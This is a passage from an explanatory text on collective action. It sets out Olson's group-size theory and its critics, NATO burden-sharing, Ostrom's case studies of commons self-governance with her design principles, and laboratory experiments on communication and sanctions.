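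A group can contain both kinds of member, for example one large member who gets half the gain and five small ones who get a tenth each. Once the large member has bought 3 units, a little more would cost a small member 6 per unit and bring him only 1.2, so nobody adds anything and the group stays at half its best level. The large member pays the whole cost but gets only half the benefit. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, and said he meant no moral judgment by the word.

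The group would reach 6 units if its members split the cost of each extra unit in the same proportions as the gain. The large member would pay *T* for another unit worth 6 to him, and each small member would pay 0.2*T* for the same unit, worth 1.2 to him, so they would all want to stop at 6 units.

| | Units | Large member nets | Each small member nets | Group nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large member buys alone | 3 | 7 | 3.6 | 25 |
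| All share the cost in proportion to gain | 6 | 17 | 3.4 | 34 |

The small members would turn this down, because each does slightly better by paying nothing. If the large member also covered the fixed cost of 2, each small member would net 3.6, the same as before, and the large one would net 16. Any further concession would win the small members over, so a bargain that benefits everyone is possible. But the large member has little bargaining power. As Olson observed, he can only threaten to buy less, and if he did, he would lose more than any of the others.

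### Privileged, intermediate and latent groups

Olson called a group privileged if at least one member would gain by paying for some of the good alone. In the example, a group of equal members is privileged only if it has four members or fewer, because in a group of five each would get 20 per cent of the gain, too little to make paying alone worthwhile. A group of a hundred is still privileged if one member gets half the gain. A privileged group can still fail to provide the good. If two members each get half the gain, each nets 7 by paying and 18 if the other pays instead, so both may wait. Olson thought they were unlikely to keep making that mistake for ever.

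In an intermediate group, no member gains enough to pay for the good alone, but the group is small enough for each member to notice whether the others pay. If ten equal members share the cost of 6 units, each pays 3.8 for a gain of 7.2. If one stops paying, the cost to each of the other nine rises by 11 per cent, and they may stop as well. A member who expects this has a reason to keep paying, but Olson left open whether he would. The same threat sustained cooperation between the two fishing crews, and it works only if somebody notices the defection.

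A latent group is so large that nobody notices whether any one member contributes. If ten thousand people share a bill equally and one stops paying, the others each pay a hundredth of one per cent more. Nobody reacts to so small an increase, so he has nothing to fear from stopping. Large groups also have to spend more on finding their members, bargaining with them and employing staff before they can obtain any of the collective good.

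Olson's remedy for a latent group was the selective incentive, which rewards or punishes each member according to whether he does his part. It has to be worth more to him than his share of the cost. It can be coercive, as taxation is, and Olson argued that most trade unions could not survive without some form of compulsory membership. It can also be a benefit that an association gives only to its members, such as a professional journal or legal help. Olson thought large lobbies attracted members mainly through such services and could lobby as a by-product.

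Selective incentives create a second collective action problem, as the manor court did, because somebody has to collect the dues and punish the people who withhold them. This is easier for a group that has already organised for another purpose, because it has done the work of setting itself up. Olson gave a better explanation of how such a group keeps going than of how a latent group first acquires the means to coerce its members.

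Olson's evidence for the advantage of small groups was weaker than his theory. He cited the sociologist John James, who studied a large bank and found that its subgroups that took action had 6.5 members on average, while those that did not had 14. But a bank may choose a small committee for a quick decision because fewer people will want to speak. Shareholders are a better example. Together they can dismiss a company's managers, but someone with a tiny holding would take on the trouble of a campaign while nearly all the gain went to the others, so even poor managers can keep their jobs.

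The boundary between intermediate and latent groups can also move. Olson accepted that a group might make contributions noticeable by publishing the names of contributors, though he knew of few practical ways to do more. Congleton (2015), in *The Logic of Collective Action and beyond*, argues that politics, technology and culture help determine how many groups are latent, so group size alone cannot show whether a group is latent.

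### Firms that cannot afford restraint

Olson started from the behaviour of firms in a competitive market. All the firms in an industry want a high price, but each also wants to sell more as long as another unit brings in more than it costs to make. So they all expand, the price falls, and they may all end up with lower profits. A small firm that cuts its own output to prevent this does even worse, since the price falls just as far and it has less to sell. Competition therefore forces each firm to act in a way that hurts them all, even if every manager understands what is happening.

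A firm can afford to cut its output to raise the price only if its share of the market is large enough. The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which an industry's sales fall when its price rises by 1 per cent. If the elasticity is a quarter, cutting the industry's output by 1 per cent raises the price by about 4 per cent. A firm that makes a quarter of the output has to cut its own production by 4 per cent to do this, and it roughly breaks even. A firm that makes a tenth has to cut its production by 10 per cent, so it loses about 6 per cent of its revenue while its rivals gain 4 per cent. Olson therefore concluded that a firm will hold back only if its share of the market is at least as large as the elasticity of demand. With a thousand equal firms, the elasticity would have to be a thousandth or less for any of them to hold back.

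The French economist Augustin Cournot reached the same result in the nineteenth century. It assumes that production costs nothing and that rivals keep their output steady. If production is costly, a firm saves money by making less, so a somewhat smaller share is enough. If rivals expand to fill the gap, the firm needs a larger share. The reasoning also applies to other kinds of restraint when one firm bears the cost and the whole industry gains, for example when a manufacturer pays for extra inspections that protect the reputation of a product its rivals also sell.

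Firms that cannot limit their own output may ask the government for a tariff or a guaranteed price. They need a lobby to get one, and a lobby is also a collective good. Olson noted that the American National Association of Manufacturers spent more than 4.6 million dollars on lobbying in 1947. A small producer has no more reason to help pay for such a campaign than to cut its own output.

### Rivals and the single holdout

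Associations that lobby for a tariff welcome new members, but firms that sell the same product would like their rivals to disappear. Olson traced the difference to the kind of good each group seeks. Customers will buy only so much at a given price, so a sale that one firm makes is lost to the others. He called this kind of good exclusive. A tariff is an inclusive good, because another firm can benefit from it without reducing the benefit to the rest. The same firms can be an exclusive group when they try to raise prices and an inclusive one when they lobby. Trade unions are often both, and Olson thought this explained why they preach working-class solidarity and also limit the number of apprentices who may enter a trade.

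The distinction matters most when somebody refuses to join in. Suppose ten firms each sell 10 units, and nine agree to cut back to 8 to raise the price. If the tenth can expand cheaply, it can sell 28 units. Total output is then 100 again, so the price returns to its original level and the nine have given up a fifth of their sales for nothing. If the nine had instead paid for a successful tariff campaign, the tenth would have benefited without paying, but the nine would still have had the tariff.

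An exclusive group therefore usually needs every member to take part, so each can hold out for most of the gain, as in an assembly that requires unanimity. All can try this at once, which makes agreement less likely. Olson allowed for an exception when a holdout's costs rise so steeply that it cannot expand much, and some cartels do last. He also concluded that rivals watch one another closely and bargain hard, while members of an inclusive group mostly decide for themselves how much to contribute. Some groups are exclusive in one respect and inclusive in another, as AI developers might be if they competed for the same customers and would all suffer from a public backlash.

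### Does size defeat a group?

In the example, the total value to the group stayed at 12*T however many people shared it, so each new member reduced what the others got. Suppose instead that each unit is worth 3 to every member, whatever the group's size. One member acting alone would then buy 1.5 units, gaining 4.5 and paying 4.25, and would do the same in a group of any size. Olson discussed this possibility in a footnote and called it "surely empirically trivial". He added that the amount supplied would be a minute fraction of what a large group ought to have.

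Oliver and Marwell (1988), in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, argued that the cost of a collective good often depends little on how many people share it. A bridge costs much the same however many people cross it, and a campaign for a new law costs the campaigners no more if the law benefits a million others. They thought Olson's claim about group size holds when the cost rises in proportion to the number who share the good. Their example was a university department that needs one computer terminal for every two people, with everyone able to use every terminal. A terminal costs 500 dollars. In a department of 10, buying one raises the buyer's own access by a tenth, so it pays only if she values full access at more than 5,000 dollars. In a department of 100, she would have to value it at more than 50,000 dollars.

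When a good costs the same however many people share it, a larger group is more likely to include someone who will pay for it. Oliver and Marwell supposed that one computer user in a hundred has both the money and the desire to connect a whole installation to an international network. About 10 per cent of installations with 10 users would then be connected, about 60 per cent of those with 100, and practically all of those with 1,000. If members differ in how much they would give, fewer contributors are needed, and fewer still in a larger group. A 125-dollar program takes 25 contributors if everyone would give 5 dollars. If gifts vary around the same average, the 20 most generous members of a group of 100 can buy it, as can the 16 most generous in a group of 10,000.

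The program example assumes much of what it is meant to explain. It assumes that people give as much as they are willing to, even though each could wait for the others, and Oliver and Marwell set aside the work of coordinating the gifts. The network example is stronger, because a single person can pay and come out ahead. Oliver and Marwell's reversal holds when the cost rises little with group size and members differ enough that a few have a large interest or large resources. If the cost rises steeply, a large group does worse unless its members differ a great deal.

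A larger group can supply more of a collective good even when its members are identical. Chamberlin (1974), in *Provision of Collective Goods As a Function of Group Size*, showed this within Olson's own framework. Someone who gets part of a good free from others is in effect richer, and he may spend some of that gain on more of the good. If so, he reduces his own contribution by less than the others have given. Suppose each person has an income of 12 and contributes half the difference between 12 and what the others give in total. One person alone gives 6. Two people give 4 each, for a total of 8, and eleven people give 1 each, for a total of 11. But the best total for the group rises much faster, from 6 for one person to 66 for eleven.

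Chamberlin's result therefore leaves intact Olson's claim that larger groups fall further short of what would be best for them, but larger groups do not necessarily supply less. Chamberlin found that the amount supplied rises with group size for inclusive goods and falls for exclusive ones, where newcomers crowd the others. In some later models, the amount falls towards zero in very large groups even if each newcomer reduces the others' benefit only slightly.

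Esteban and Ray's *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (2001) challenged Olson's claim even for prizes that members have to divide among themselves. In their model, groups compete for a prize, and a group's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. If 80 people compete with 10 for a sum of money that the winners split equally, each member of the larger group stands to gain only an eighth as much and puts in less effort. Which group is more likely to win depends on how quickly effort becomes more burdensome as a person does more.

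| When a person doubles his effort, the cost of his last hour | Larger group's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| stays the same | 11% |
| doubles | 50% |
| quadruples | 67% |

It may be easier for eighty people to give up an evening each than for ten people to give up a week each. Esteban and Ray proved that the larger group always has the better chance of winning if the cost of the last hour rises by a greater percentage than the hours do. If it rises more slowly, part of the prize has to be public, meaning that each member enjoys that part in full however large the group is. For example, if the cost rises half as fast as the hours, the larger group has the better chance once the public part makes up at least half of the prize's value to a member. Esteban and Ray expect costs to rise steeply for people who contribute time, because a day has only 24 hours, and for poor people who cannot easily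 borrow. Wealthy groups that contribute money are closer to the case in Olson's theory.

Members of a large group can win more often and still be worse off than members of a small one. In the last row of the table, each person in the smaller group still expects almost four times as much as each person in the larger one. Esteban and Ray also assumed that the first few minutes of effort are almost no burden, so everyone does something. If taking part meant a train journey to the capital, a person whose share of the prize was a few pence would stay at home, and Olson's conclusion could hold again.

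Laboratory results also count against the simple rule that larger groups cooperate less. *Group Size and the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods* (1991) described experiments with groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100 that contradicted this common view. *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited* tested groups of up to 100 people in which one person's contribution made almost no difference, and found that they provided the good in much the same way as small groups. However, members of a laboratory group do not have to find one another or pay for an organisation, and Olson counted those costs among the reasons why large groups fail.

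Critics of Olson's claim about group size have mostly disputed it for inclusive goods. For firms that compete for the same customers, Olson's and Chamberlin's theories both imply that more rivals make restraint harder.

### Who pays for an alliance

An alliance is a small group with very unequal members, so it is a good test of the "exploitation" of the great by the small. If an alliance deters an attack, it protects every member, including those that spend little on their armed forces. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, therefore concluded that allies will together spend less on defence than would be best for them, and that the larger ones will pay more than their proportional share. They supported these conclusions with figures from NATO and the United Nations.

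Figures for 1964 in *International Alliances*, a set of University of Georgia lecture notes, broadly fit the second conclusion. The United States spent 9.0 per cent of its national income on defence, Britain 7.0 per cent and France 6.7 per cent, while Belgium spent 3.7 per cent and Denmark 3.3 per cent. Denmark had the third-highest income per person in the alliance, so poverty does not explain its low spending. Among the twelve members with complete figures, the United States had 60 per cent of the combined income and paid 71 per cent of the combined defence spending.

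Some of this American money paid for forces in Asia rather than the protection of NATO allies. Some small members were also exceptions. Turkey spent 5.8 per cent, more than West Germany, whose economy was 13 times as large. Portugal had one of the smallest economies in the alliance but spent a larger share than Britain, because it was fighting to keep Angola and its other African colonies, which did little to protect allies such as Denmark.

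Boyer (1990), in *A simple and untraditional analysis of western alliance burden‐sharing*, listed four assumptions behind the original model: defence is a pure public good for the allies, each ally decides on its spending without consulting the others, the alliance produces only one public good, and every member produces defence equally efficiently. Portugal's case conflicts with the first assumption, and so do many other uses of armies. Troops can guard their own coast or put down a revolt at home, and a division stationed on one border cannot defend another at the same time.

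Economists who allowed for these private benefits expected the division of the burden to change with NATO's strategy. In the early 1960s NATO relied heavily on the threat of American nuclear retaliation, which could protect every ally at once. In 1967 it adopted a strategy that gave more weight to conventional forces, so small members had more reason to pay for their own. The pattern of 1964 has since weakened. In 2024 Poland spent more than 4 per cent of its national income on defence, a larger share than the United States, and Estonia spent about the same share as the United States. Both countries border Russia and would be among the first to suffer if deterrence failed.

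## Ostrom's evidence that users can govern themselves

The two suspects in the prisoner's dilemma cannot change their situation, because the prosecutor keeps them apart and decides what each will get. Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the Commons*, objected that scholars and officials had come to treat fishermen and herdsmen as if they were prisoners too. But herdsmen who live in one village may be able to change the rules they face, by limiting cattle and fining anyone who exceeds the limit. Some groups manage this and others don't, so only examining the particular case can show whether its users are trapped.

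Many of Hardin's readers concluded that a government had to take charge of shared resources. Ostrom examined this advice with a game between two herders. Each earns 10 if both keep to the limit and 0 if neither does. If only one keeps to it, he loses 1 and the other earns 11, so cheating brings an extra 1 whatever the other herder does. An agency that fines every cheat 2, and nobody else, makes honesty the better choice. But suppose that the agency makes mistakes, and fines a cheat with probability *y* and an honest herder with probability *x*. Honesty then pays only if

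2*y* − 2*x* > 1,

that is, if *y* exceeds *x* by more than 0.5. An agency that judges seven herders in ten correctly, whether they are honest or not, has a *y* of 0.7 and an *x* of 0.3. Both herders therefore cheat, and after the fines each ends up with −1.4 on average, which is worse than having no agency. A fine above 2.5 would make honesty pay again, but honest herders would have to pay it three times in ten. Outside control depends on somebody knowing who is cheating, and the people who recommended it usually left out the cost of finding out.

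### Törbel's summer pastures

Törbel is a Swiss village of about 600 people on a steep mountainside in the canton of Valais. Its families have long owned their grain plots, gardens and hay meadows privately and shared the high summer pastures, the forests and the waste land. The anthropologist Robert Netting, whose research Ostrom used, found written records of these arrangements dating back to 1224. On 1 February 1483 the residents signed articles founding an association to regulate the shared land.

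An outsider who bought land in the village gained no right to the commons unless the existing holders admitted him. From 1517 no citizen could send more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed through the winter, a limit that many English manors also used. A local official fined anyone who exceeded his number and kept half of the fine. The limit was easy to check because hired herdsmen looked after all the cows together and each family's share of the summer's cheese depended on how many it had sent. The cattle owners met once a year to elect officials and organise repairs to paths and huts, and each contributed labour or fees in proportion to the number of his cows.

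The villagers divided timber just as carefully. A forester marked the trees that were ready for cutting, the households formed teams to fell them and pile the logs into roughly equal stacks, and a lottery decided who got which stack. Since no household knew which stack it would get, none gained by making one bigger than the rest. Anyone who cut wood outside the set time of year was plainly breaking the rules.

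Netting found that the land had kept its productivity for centuries, and that the villagers had improved the pastures by weeding and manuring them. The rules were probably not the only reason, because until the nineteenth century late marriage, frequent celibacy and emigration held down the number of people who needed the land.

Törbel's villagers chose to keep their high pasture in common, although they had practised private ownership lower down the mountain for at least five centuries. Some economists held that private ownership would solve the overuse of grazing land at once. Netting thought that common ownership suited land that has low and unreliable yields per acre, cannot be improved much and is useful only in large tracts. Fencing such land costs a great deal relative to the value of the grass, and rain may miss a private owner's plot. Some form of common property covered about four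 fifths of Switzerland's alpine land, and researchers seldom reported overuse there.

### Valencia's irrigation courts

Water is harder to track than cows, and a farmer at the head of a canal can take it before it reaches his neighbours. On 29 May 1435, 84 farmers who drew water from two canals near Valencia, in eastern Spain, met to approve written rules. The rules covered who had a right to water, how the farmers would share it in good years and bad, and what fines they would impose. Some of Valencia's customs were older than the Christian reconquest of the city in 1238. When Ostrom wrote about the farmers there, they had been meeting to revise their rules for about 550 years.

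When water is low, as it usually is, the farmers along a canal irrigate in a fixed order from its head to its end. Each may take as much as his crops need as long as he wastes none. If he is not ready at his gate when the water arrives, he has to wait for the next round. In a severe drought, crops in the greatest need come first, and officials decide how long each farmer may keep his gate open. The farmers elect their canal's chief official, the syndic, who must farm land on the canal and who employs guards. The farmers also guard the water unpaid, since each man waiting for his turn has good reason to watch the man ahead of him.

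On Thursday mornings the syndics of seven canals sit as a court outside the Apostles' Door of Valencia's cathedral. Farmers present their cases in front of a crowd, without lawyers. The syndic whose canal is in dispute takes no part in the judgment, and the court decides immediately.

For evidence of how well such rules worked, Ostrom turned to Castellón, an irrigated district with a similar system, whose books of fines survive for 1443 and 1486. The historian Thomas Glick counted 441 fines in the first year and 499 in the second. About a thousand households irrigated there. If the rotation took two weeks, each had around 25 chances a year to take water illegally, or 25,000 in all. The books record about 200 such thefts a year, a rate of 0.8 per cent. The guards must have missed some, but they would have had to miss more than nine in ten for the true rate to reach 10 per cent. The fines were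 small, a few pennies at most, and officials adjusted them to the gravity of the offence and probably to what the offender could afford.

### The groundwater under Los Angeles

Nobody knows who first proposed the rules in Törbel or Valencia, or how supporters won over opponents. Ostrom could study this in southern California, where she did fieldwork in the late 1950s and early 1960s among cities, companies and farmers that pumped water from the same underground basins.

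California's law encouraged groundwater users to pump too much. If the basin had water to spare, an owner of the land above it had a stronger claim than a city that pumped water for use elsewhere. If the basin had no water to spare and the city had pumped openly for five years, the city could acquire the stronger claim. Since nobody knew how much water the basin held or how much the others were taking, nobody knew whose claim would prevail. Lawyers advised their clients to pump what they needed and defend themselves in court later. Water levels fell, and seawater began to enter the wells along the coast.

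In the inland Raymond Basin, the city of Pasadena pumped as much as the other 30 producers combined. From 1914 to 1923 Pasadena acted like the large member in Olson's example and paid to spread floodwater over gravel beds, where the water sank into the basin for everyone to use. By the 1930s the city was no longer willing to do so much for neighbours who paid nothing. It tried to negotiate a joint reduction in pumping, failed, and in 1937 sued the city of Alhambra and 30 other producers.

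Before the lawsuit, producers who failed to agree would have gone on racing one another to pump, but now a judge would divide the water among them. In Ostrom's simplified figures, the landowners were pumping 12,000 acre-feet a year and the cities and water companies 18,000, while the basin could supply only 22,000. (An acre-foot covers an acre of land with water one foot deep.) A judge who favoured the landowners might leave the others with 10,000, and one who favoured the cities and companies might leave the landowners with 4,000. If everybody cut back in the same proportion, the landowners would keep 8,800 and the others 13,200, and neither side would risk the worst outcome. Once serious talks began, all but two of the 32 parties signed an agreement along these lines within six months. One of the two signed later, and in December 1944 the judge made the terms binding on the company that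 still refused.

The West Basin, beside the ocean, was a harder case. It had about 500 producers, none of them dominant, and those inland had less to fear from seawater than those on the coast. By 1952 they were pumping 90,000 acre-feet a year, and the court's expert recommended 30,000. The producers had already formed an association that commissioned engineering reports and sent them to every member. Its committee worked out a cut of 25 to 30 per cent, which its engineers thought everyone could bear. Nobody who signed had to cut back until producers with at least 80 per cent of the rights had signed, so nobody risked cutting back alone. For producers who wanted to conserve the basin but doubted the others, this solved the problem of the two stag hunters. The agreement passed the 80 per cent mark in November 1954.

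The inland city of Hawthorne refused to sign and pumped more than before, which saved it at least $100,000 while the water level beneath it sank. The court's final judgment in 1961 also bound Hawthorne, which appealed and lost. The litigation took 18 years and cost perhaps $3 million. Producers in the neighbouring Central Basin learned from these difficulties and settled in four years for about $450,000.

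The producers also kept to their limits afterwards. Each reports its pumping every year to a court-appointed official called a watermaster, and all of them receive one another's figures. When the Moneta Water Company exceeded its allocation for a couple of years, the watermaster spent several pages of an annual report describing its activities, and the company soon complied. In 1985, water in the three basins cost about $185 to $236 per acre-foot. It would have cost about $740 or more if the users had destroyed the basins and had to import all their water.

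These users governed themselves with help from the state. California provided the courts and the experts, paid a third of the cost of monitoring, and forced the holdouts to comply. But the producers wrote the limits themselves, and no official had to devise a plan and impose it on them.

They also paid for much of the work of making rules, which Olson's theory would not lead us to expect of a large group. Ostrom's explanation was that they worked in stages, starting with steps that cost little, such as forming an association with modest dues. The association then gave everyone the same reliable information about the basin, which made a lawsuit look worthwhile, and the settlement gave the producers a reason to tax themselves. In 1959 they helped create a public district that charges for every acre-foot pumped and uses the money to refill the basins. Someone who looked only at the total cost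 might have predicted that they would never begin.

### Where users failed

Bodrum, on Turkey's Aegean coast, had a successful inshore fishery until the 1970s. The government then encouraged some fishermen to build larger trawlers and seldom enforced the rule requiring trawlers to stay at least three miles from shore. The trawlers' early profits attracted more boats, until the fleet as a whole earned less than it spent. The total catch stayed about the same while the catch per day of effort fell sharply. Gordon's theory of the open fishery predicts much the same waste.

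By 1983 about 400 fishermen worked at Bodrum, competing with part-timers, sport fishermen and charter boats. The ecologist Fikret Berkes counted six groups with different equipment and different aims, so a limit on any one method would have benefited some at the expense of others. Nobody limited the number of licences. The ministry in charge of fishing rules employed no agents to enforce them, and a cooperative that had tried to mediate no longer existed. The nearby Bay of Izmir was just as overcrowded, although the coast guard patrolled it and trawlers could hardly operate there, so trawlers alone don't explain the overcrowding at Bodrum. In both places the users had no common body through which to agree on limits. At Alanya, 400 kilometres away, fishermen under the same national government had devised their own system for taking turns at the fishing sites.

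The fishermen of Mawelle, a village in southern Sri Lanka, had rules and still failed. They caught anchovies with half-mile nets hauled in from the beach, which had room for only two nets at once. A fixed sequence gave every net its turn at the better site and at the profitable dawn haul. Three men were murdered in the village during the two years the anthropologist Paul Alexander lived there, but he never saw a dispute about whose turn it was.

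The sequence shared out the beach fairly, but it did not limit the number of nets. Eight men owned equal shares in each net, so if there were 20 nets, a man with one share received 1/160 of the catch. If two sons inherited his share, each would get 1/320. If one of them joined seven other men in building a new net, he would get 1/168, nearly twice as much, and everybody else would get slightly less. He had the same incentive as the herdsman, and it grew stronger in the 1940s, when a new road and an ice factory raised the price of fish. The number of nets rose from 32 in 1933 to 71 in 1945. By 1971 the village had about 100 nets, though it could have made good use of only 20 to 30, and the average net was used seven times a year.

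The fishermen knew what was happening and petitioned for a limit. In 1946 an official granted one that largely held for nearly twenty years. Then a newcomer asked his member of parliament for permission to add nets, and the rival party's candidate promised more. The villagers kept the 24 new nets out by restarting the sequence before those nets' turn came. In 1966 this led to a fight at sea, and the government sent police who stayed for weeks to make sure the new nets took their turns. Mawelle's fishermen could make rules and keep them, but they could not enforce a limit that politicians were willing to override.

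The legal tools that had worked in Los Angeles were not enough in the Mojave Desert to the north-east. In 1966 an agency covering a large area with 15 groundwater basins sued to settle all users' water rights at once, with a lawyer who had worked on the West and Central Basin cases. It treated the whole region as a single overdrawn basin although, according to a state report, two large parts of it were not overdrawn. The users had formed no associations in which they could discuss their differences. Large pumpers, small pumpers, developers and opponents of growth came into conflict, and the agency suspended the case in 1974. When Ostrom wrote, the users still had not agreed on a limit to pumping.

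Governments can fail at the same task. In Sri Lanka's large public irrigation schemes, farmers paid little or nothing for water, rice tolerates too much water better than too little, and standing water saves farmers from weeding. Farmers near the top of a canal therefore flooded their fields, while land lower down got too little. One major scheme, Uda Walawe, irrigated a third of the area its planners had promised. Officials reorganised the administration of such schemes several times without winning the farmers' cooperation. An experiment in one large system did better by organising farmers from the ground up.

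### How much the cases prove

Ostrom and her colleagues found references to nearly 1,000 case studies, scattered across fields such as anthropology, history and rural sociology, and their list later approached 5,000. They looked for studies based on long fieldwork that described the resource, its users, their rules and the results. They screened more than 500 and found enough detail to code and compare 44 subgroups of fishermen and 47 irrigation systems. Tang (1989), in *Institutions and Collective Action in Irrigation Systems*, wrote that farmers on a shared canal have to coordinate both investing in the system and dividing the water. He argued that most systems deteriorate quickly if farmers fail to coordinate.

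None of the specific rules that the group coded predicted success, because the same rule can help in one place and do harm in another. Among Ostrom's long-lived cases in eastern Spain, Valencia's farmers take water in a fixed order until their crops have enough, while Murcia's each get a fixed length of time. In Alicante, which has had a dam since 1594, farmers buy water at an auction. An auction suits a place where everyone can see how much water is in store. Valencia's river had no large dam until 1951, so its farmers could not know in advance how much water an hour would bring.

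A single village that managed its own pasture for five hundred years is enough to refute Hardin's claim that the only choice is between private enterprise and socialism, but it does not show how often villages succeed. Ostrom chose one set of cases because they had lasted, and wrote that they showed "the feasibility (but obviously not the likelihood)" of lasting self-government. Groups that gave up after a few years are also less likely to have left records or attracted an anthropologist, so even her wider collection of cases cannot give a success rate.

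Ostrom's cases contradict Olson less than they contradict Hardin. Olson allowed for coercion, and every success described here used fines or a court order. The cases refute the view that coercion has to come from outside the group, since the villagers of Törbel and the farmers of Valencia elected and paid the people who fined them.

The long-lived groups also had advantages that did not come from their rules. Their populations were stable, and people expected their grandchildren to farm the same land, so they valued the future highly, as cooperation in a repeated game requires. A reputation for honesty was useful to them in many other dealings. Members did not differ greatly in wealth, skill or ethnicity. The California producers show that people other than villagers can succeed, though they too could not easily move away from the basin.

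### How the design principles work

No particular rule explained success, so Ostrom looked for more general features that the lasting groups shared. She listed eight, which she called design principles, but she was not yet willing to call them necessary conditions. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) compared them with 91 later studies and split the first, second and fourth into two parts each. The revised list follows, with slightly simplified wording.

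| Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 1A. User boundaries | It is clear who has a right to use the resource and who does not. |
| 1B. Resource boundaries | It is clear where the resource ends and its surroundings begin. |
| 2A. Fit with local conditions | The rules suit the local society and environment. |
| 2B. Benefits in line with costs | What users may take is in proportion to the labour, materials or money they must contribute. |
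| 3. Collective choice | Most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them. |
| 4A. Monitoring users | Monitors who answer to the users check what each one takes and contributes. |
| 4B. Monitoring the resource | Monitors who answer to the users check the condition of the resource. |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | Penalties depend on the seriousness and context of the offence. |
| 6. Conflict resolution | Users and officials can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and locally. |
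| 7. Right to organise | Outside governments do not challenge the users' right to make their own rules. |
| 8. Nested enterprises | In larger systems, users organise these tasks at several levels. |

To explain why people keep such rules, Ostrom used an idea from the political scientist Margaret Levi, who had studied taxpayers. Most taxpayers pay without anyone forcing them at that moment, but they know that the state can punish evaders. They would stop paying if they thought that most others were evading or that the government was not keeping its side of the bargain. Levi called this quasi-voluntary compliance. Similarly, a commoner promises to keep the rules, except in a dire emergency, as long as the others do. This puts him in a position close to that of a player in an assurance game. The principles help by increasing what he gains when everyone complies, or by giving him better reasons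 to believe that the others will.

Clear boundaries protect what a farmer gains from maintaining a shared canal. If anyone may use the canal, a farmer who spends a week clearing it is working partly for strangers. He also has little reason to leave water or fish for next year, because an outsider may take them first. Boundaries alone are not enough, since a small group of insiders can also ruin a resource.

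Rules that fit local conditions are easier to follow. The political scientist Margaret McKean described a Japanese village, Hirano, whose headman decided each year when people could enter the common land. A patrolling guard once found 30 villagers there before the opening day, some of them heads of leading households. They were cutting poles to support their vegetables and believed they would lose the whole crop if they waited. They paid their fine as a donation to the village school. What users contribute should also be in proportion to what they receive, because a farmer who pays more towards guards and repairs than his water is worth does better to leave the scheme. In the Spanish systems, those who receive the most water therefore pay the most.

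Users who can change the rules can correct mistakes like the headman's and drop rules that nobody can enforce. Ostrom did not think that agreement alone would hold people to a rule. A promise of restraint made before the dry season is much harder to keep while the crop is dying. And the people who obeyed Törbel's articles in later centuries had never agreed to them.

Monitoring raises Olson's problem again, since everyone gains when one user catches a thief. Ostrom replied that good rules make monitoring easier and give the monitor a private benefit. Where farmers take turns using a canal, each watches his neighbour while waiting for his own turn. Guards in Spain kept part of the fines, and those in the Japanese villages kept the cash and sake they demanded from offenders. A user who checks on others also learns whether he is the only one holding back, which he needs to know before deciding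 whether to continue. By checking the resource, he can learn whether everyone's restraint is achieving anything.

A small fine ends the theft, damages the offender's reputation and shows him that the guards are likely to catch others who try the same thing, even if the fine itself looks too weak to deter a farmer who is about to lose his harvest. A heavy penalty for one lapse in a desperate week might turn a reliable man against the rules. Users keep harsh penalties for repeat offenders, and in the Japanese villages these could go as far as banishment.

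No group in these cases answered a single offence with permanent retaliation, and Ostrom knew of no other case in which one had. Castellón's irrigation system, with some 200 recorded thefts a year, could not have survived such a policy for a month. Users instead tolerated offences less when the potential harm was greater. During the depression of the 1930s, almost everyone in one Japanese village knew that almost everyone else was taking wood illegally. The inspectors kept quiet because they believed the hardship would pass, the offenders tried to limit what they took, and the commons survived. In the village of Shiwa, all the adult men patrolled the dikes together every night during a severe drought, when a single break could have ruined many farmers.

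Cheap ways of settling disputes are useful because even a simple rule can be unclear. If every household must send one person for a day to clean the canal, someone will send a child, and someone else will claim that four hours counts as a day. Unless the users can settle such questions, households that send their strongest worker will start to feel foolish and stop doing so. People who break a rule by mistake also need a way to make up for it.

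The right to organise protects all the other arrangements from people who want to avoid them. In Mawelle, a man who disliked the limit on nets could bypass the village and appeal to his member of parliament. If outside officials recognise local rules even minimally, users may be able to enforce those rules themselves.

In larger systems, neighbours on one small canal cannot manage the river that feeds it, so Spanish irrigators organise at three or four levels, from the small canal upwards. Around Los Angeles, the district that the producers helped create buys water to refill the basins, the county's engineers put it into the ground, and the watermaster measures how much everyone takes out. The producers' associations question officials from all these bodies at their meetings. Ostrom called such an arrangement polycentric because it has many decision-making centres that are formally independent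 but take account of one another.

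## Experiments and tests of the design principles

Case studies cannot separate the effects of a village's rules from the effects of everything else about the village. Törbel had officials and fines, but it also had families who expected their grandchildren to use the same pasture. In a laboratory, researchers can allow fines in one group but not in a similar one. Ostrom and her colleagues did this with the commons game described earlier, in which eight people divide their tokens between a shared resource and a safe alternative that pays 5 per token.

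### Talk and fines in the laboratory

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, asked whether people can make and keep agreements when nobody outside the group enforces them. The title alludes to Thomas Hobbes, who held that covenants without the sword are only words. Eight volunteers at separate computers decided in each round how many tokens to put into a shared resource. They took home what they earned, usually $15 to $25. Each player received 10 tokens per round in one version of the game and 25 in another. In both versions, the theory predicts that self-interested players will earn only about 40 per cent of the possible surplus.

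Groups that could not talk did about as badly as the theory predicts, or worse. Ostrom (2002), in *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions*, reported that they kept 34 per cent of the surplus when each member had 10 tokens and 21 per cent when each had 25. The theory predicted individual choices less well, since hardly anyone settled on the equilibrium choice of 8 tokens. Many followed a rule of thumb, putting more tokens into the resource when each had earned over 5 in the last round and fewer when each had earned under 5, so the total rose and fell repeatedly.

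The experimenters then changed the rules. These are the results for groups with 25 tokens each:

| What the players could do | Share of possible surplus | Share left after fees and fines | Broken agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose in silence | 21% | – | – |
| Talk once | 55% | – | 25% |
| Talk before every round | 73% | – | 13% |
| Fine each other, without talking | 37% | 9% | – |
| Talk once, then fine each other | 85% | 67% | – |
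| Talk, then vote for their own fines | 93% | 90% | 4% |

The ranking of these results is more reliable than the exact figures. *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1998) had given −3 per cent for silent groups with 25 tokens and 62 per cent for those that talked before every round.

Groups whose members had 10 tokens each and met before every round obtained 99 per cent of the surplus. In theory, talk should not have helped, since the players still chose in secret afterwards. Players exceeded the agreed amount in only 19 of 368 decisions. Groups that had to raise money from their members to pay for the right to talk still obtained about 80 per cent.

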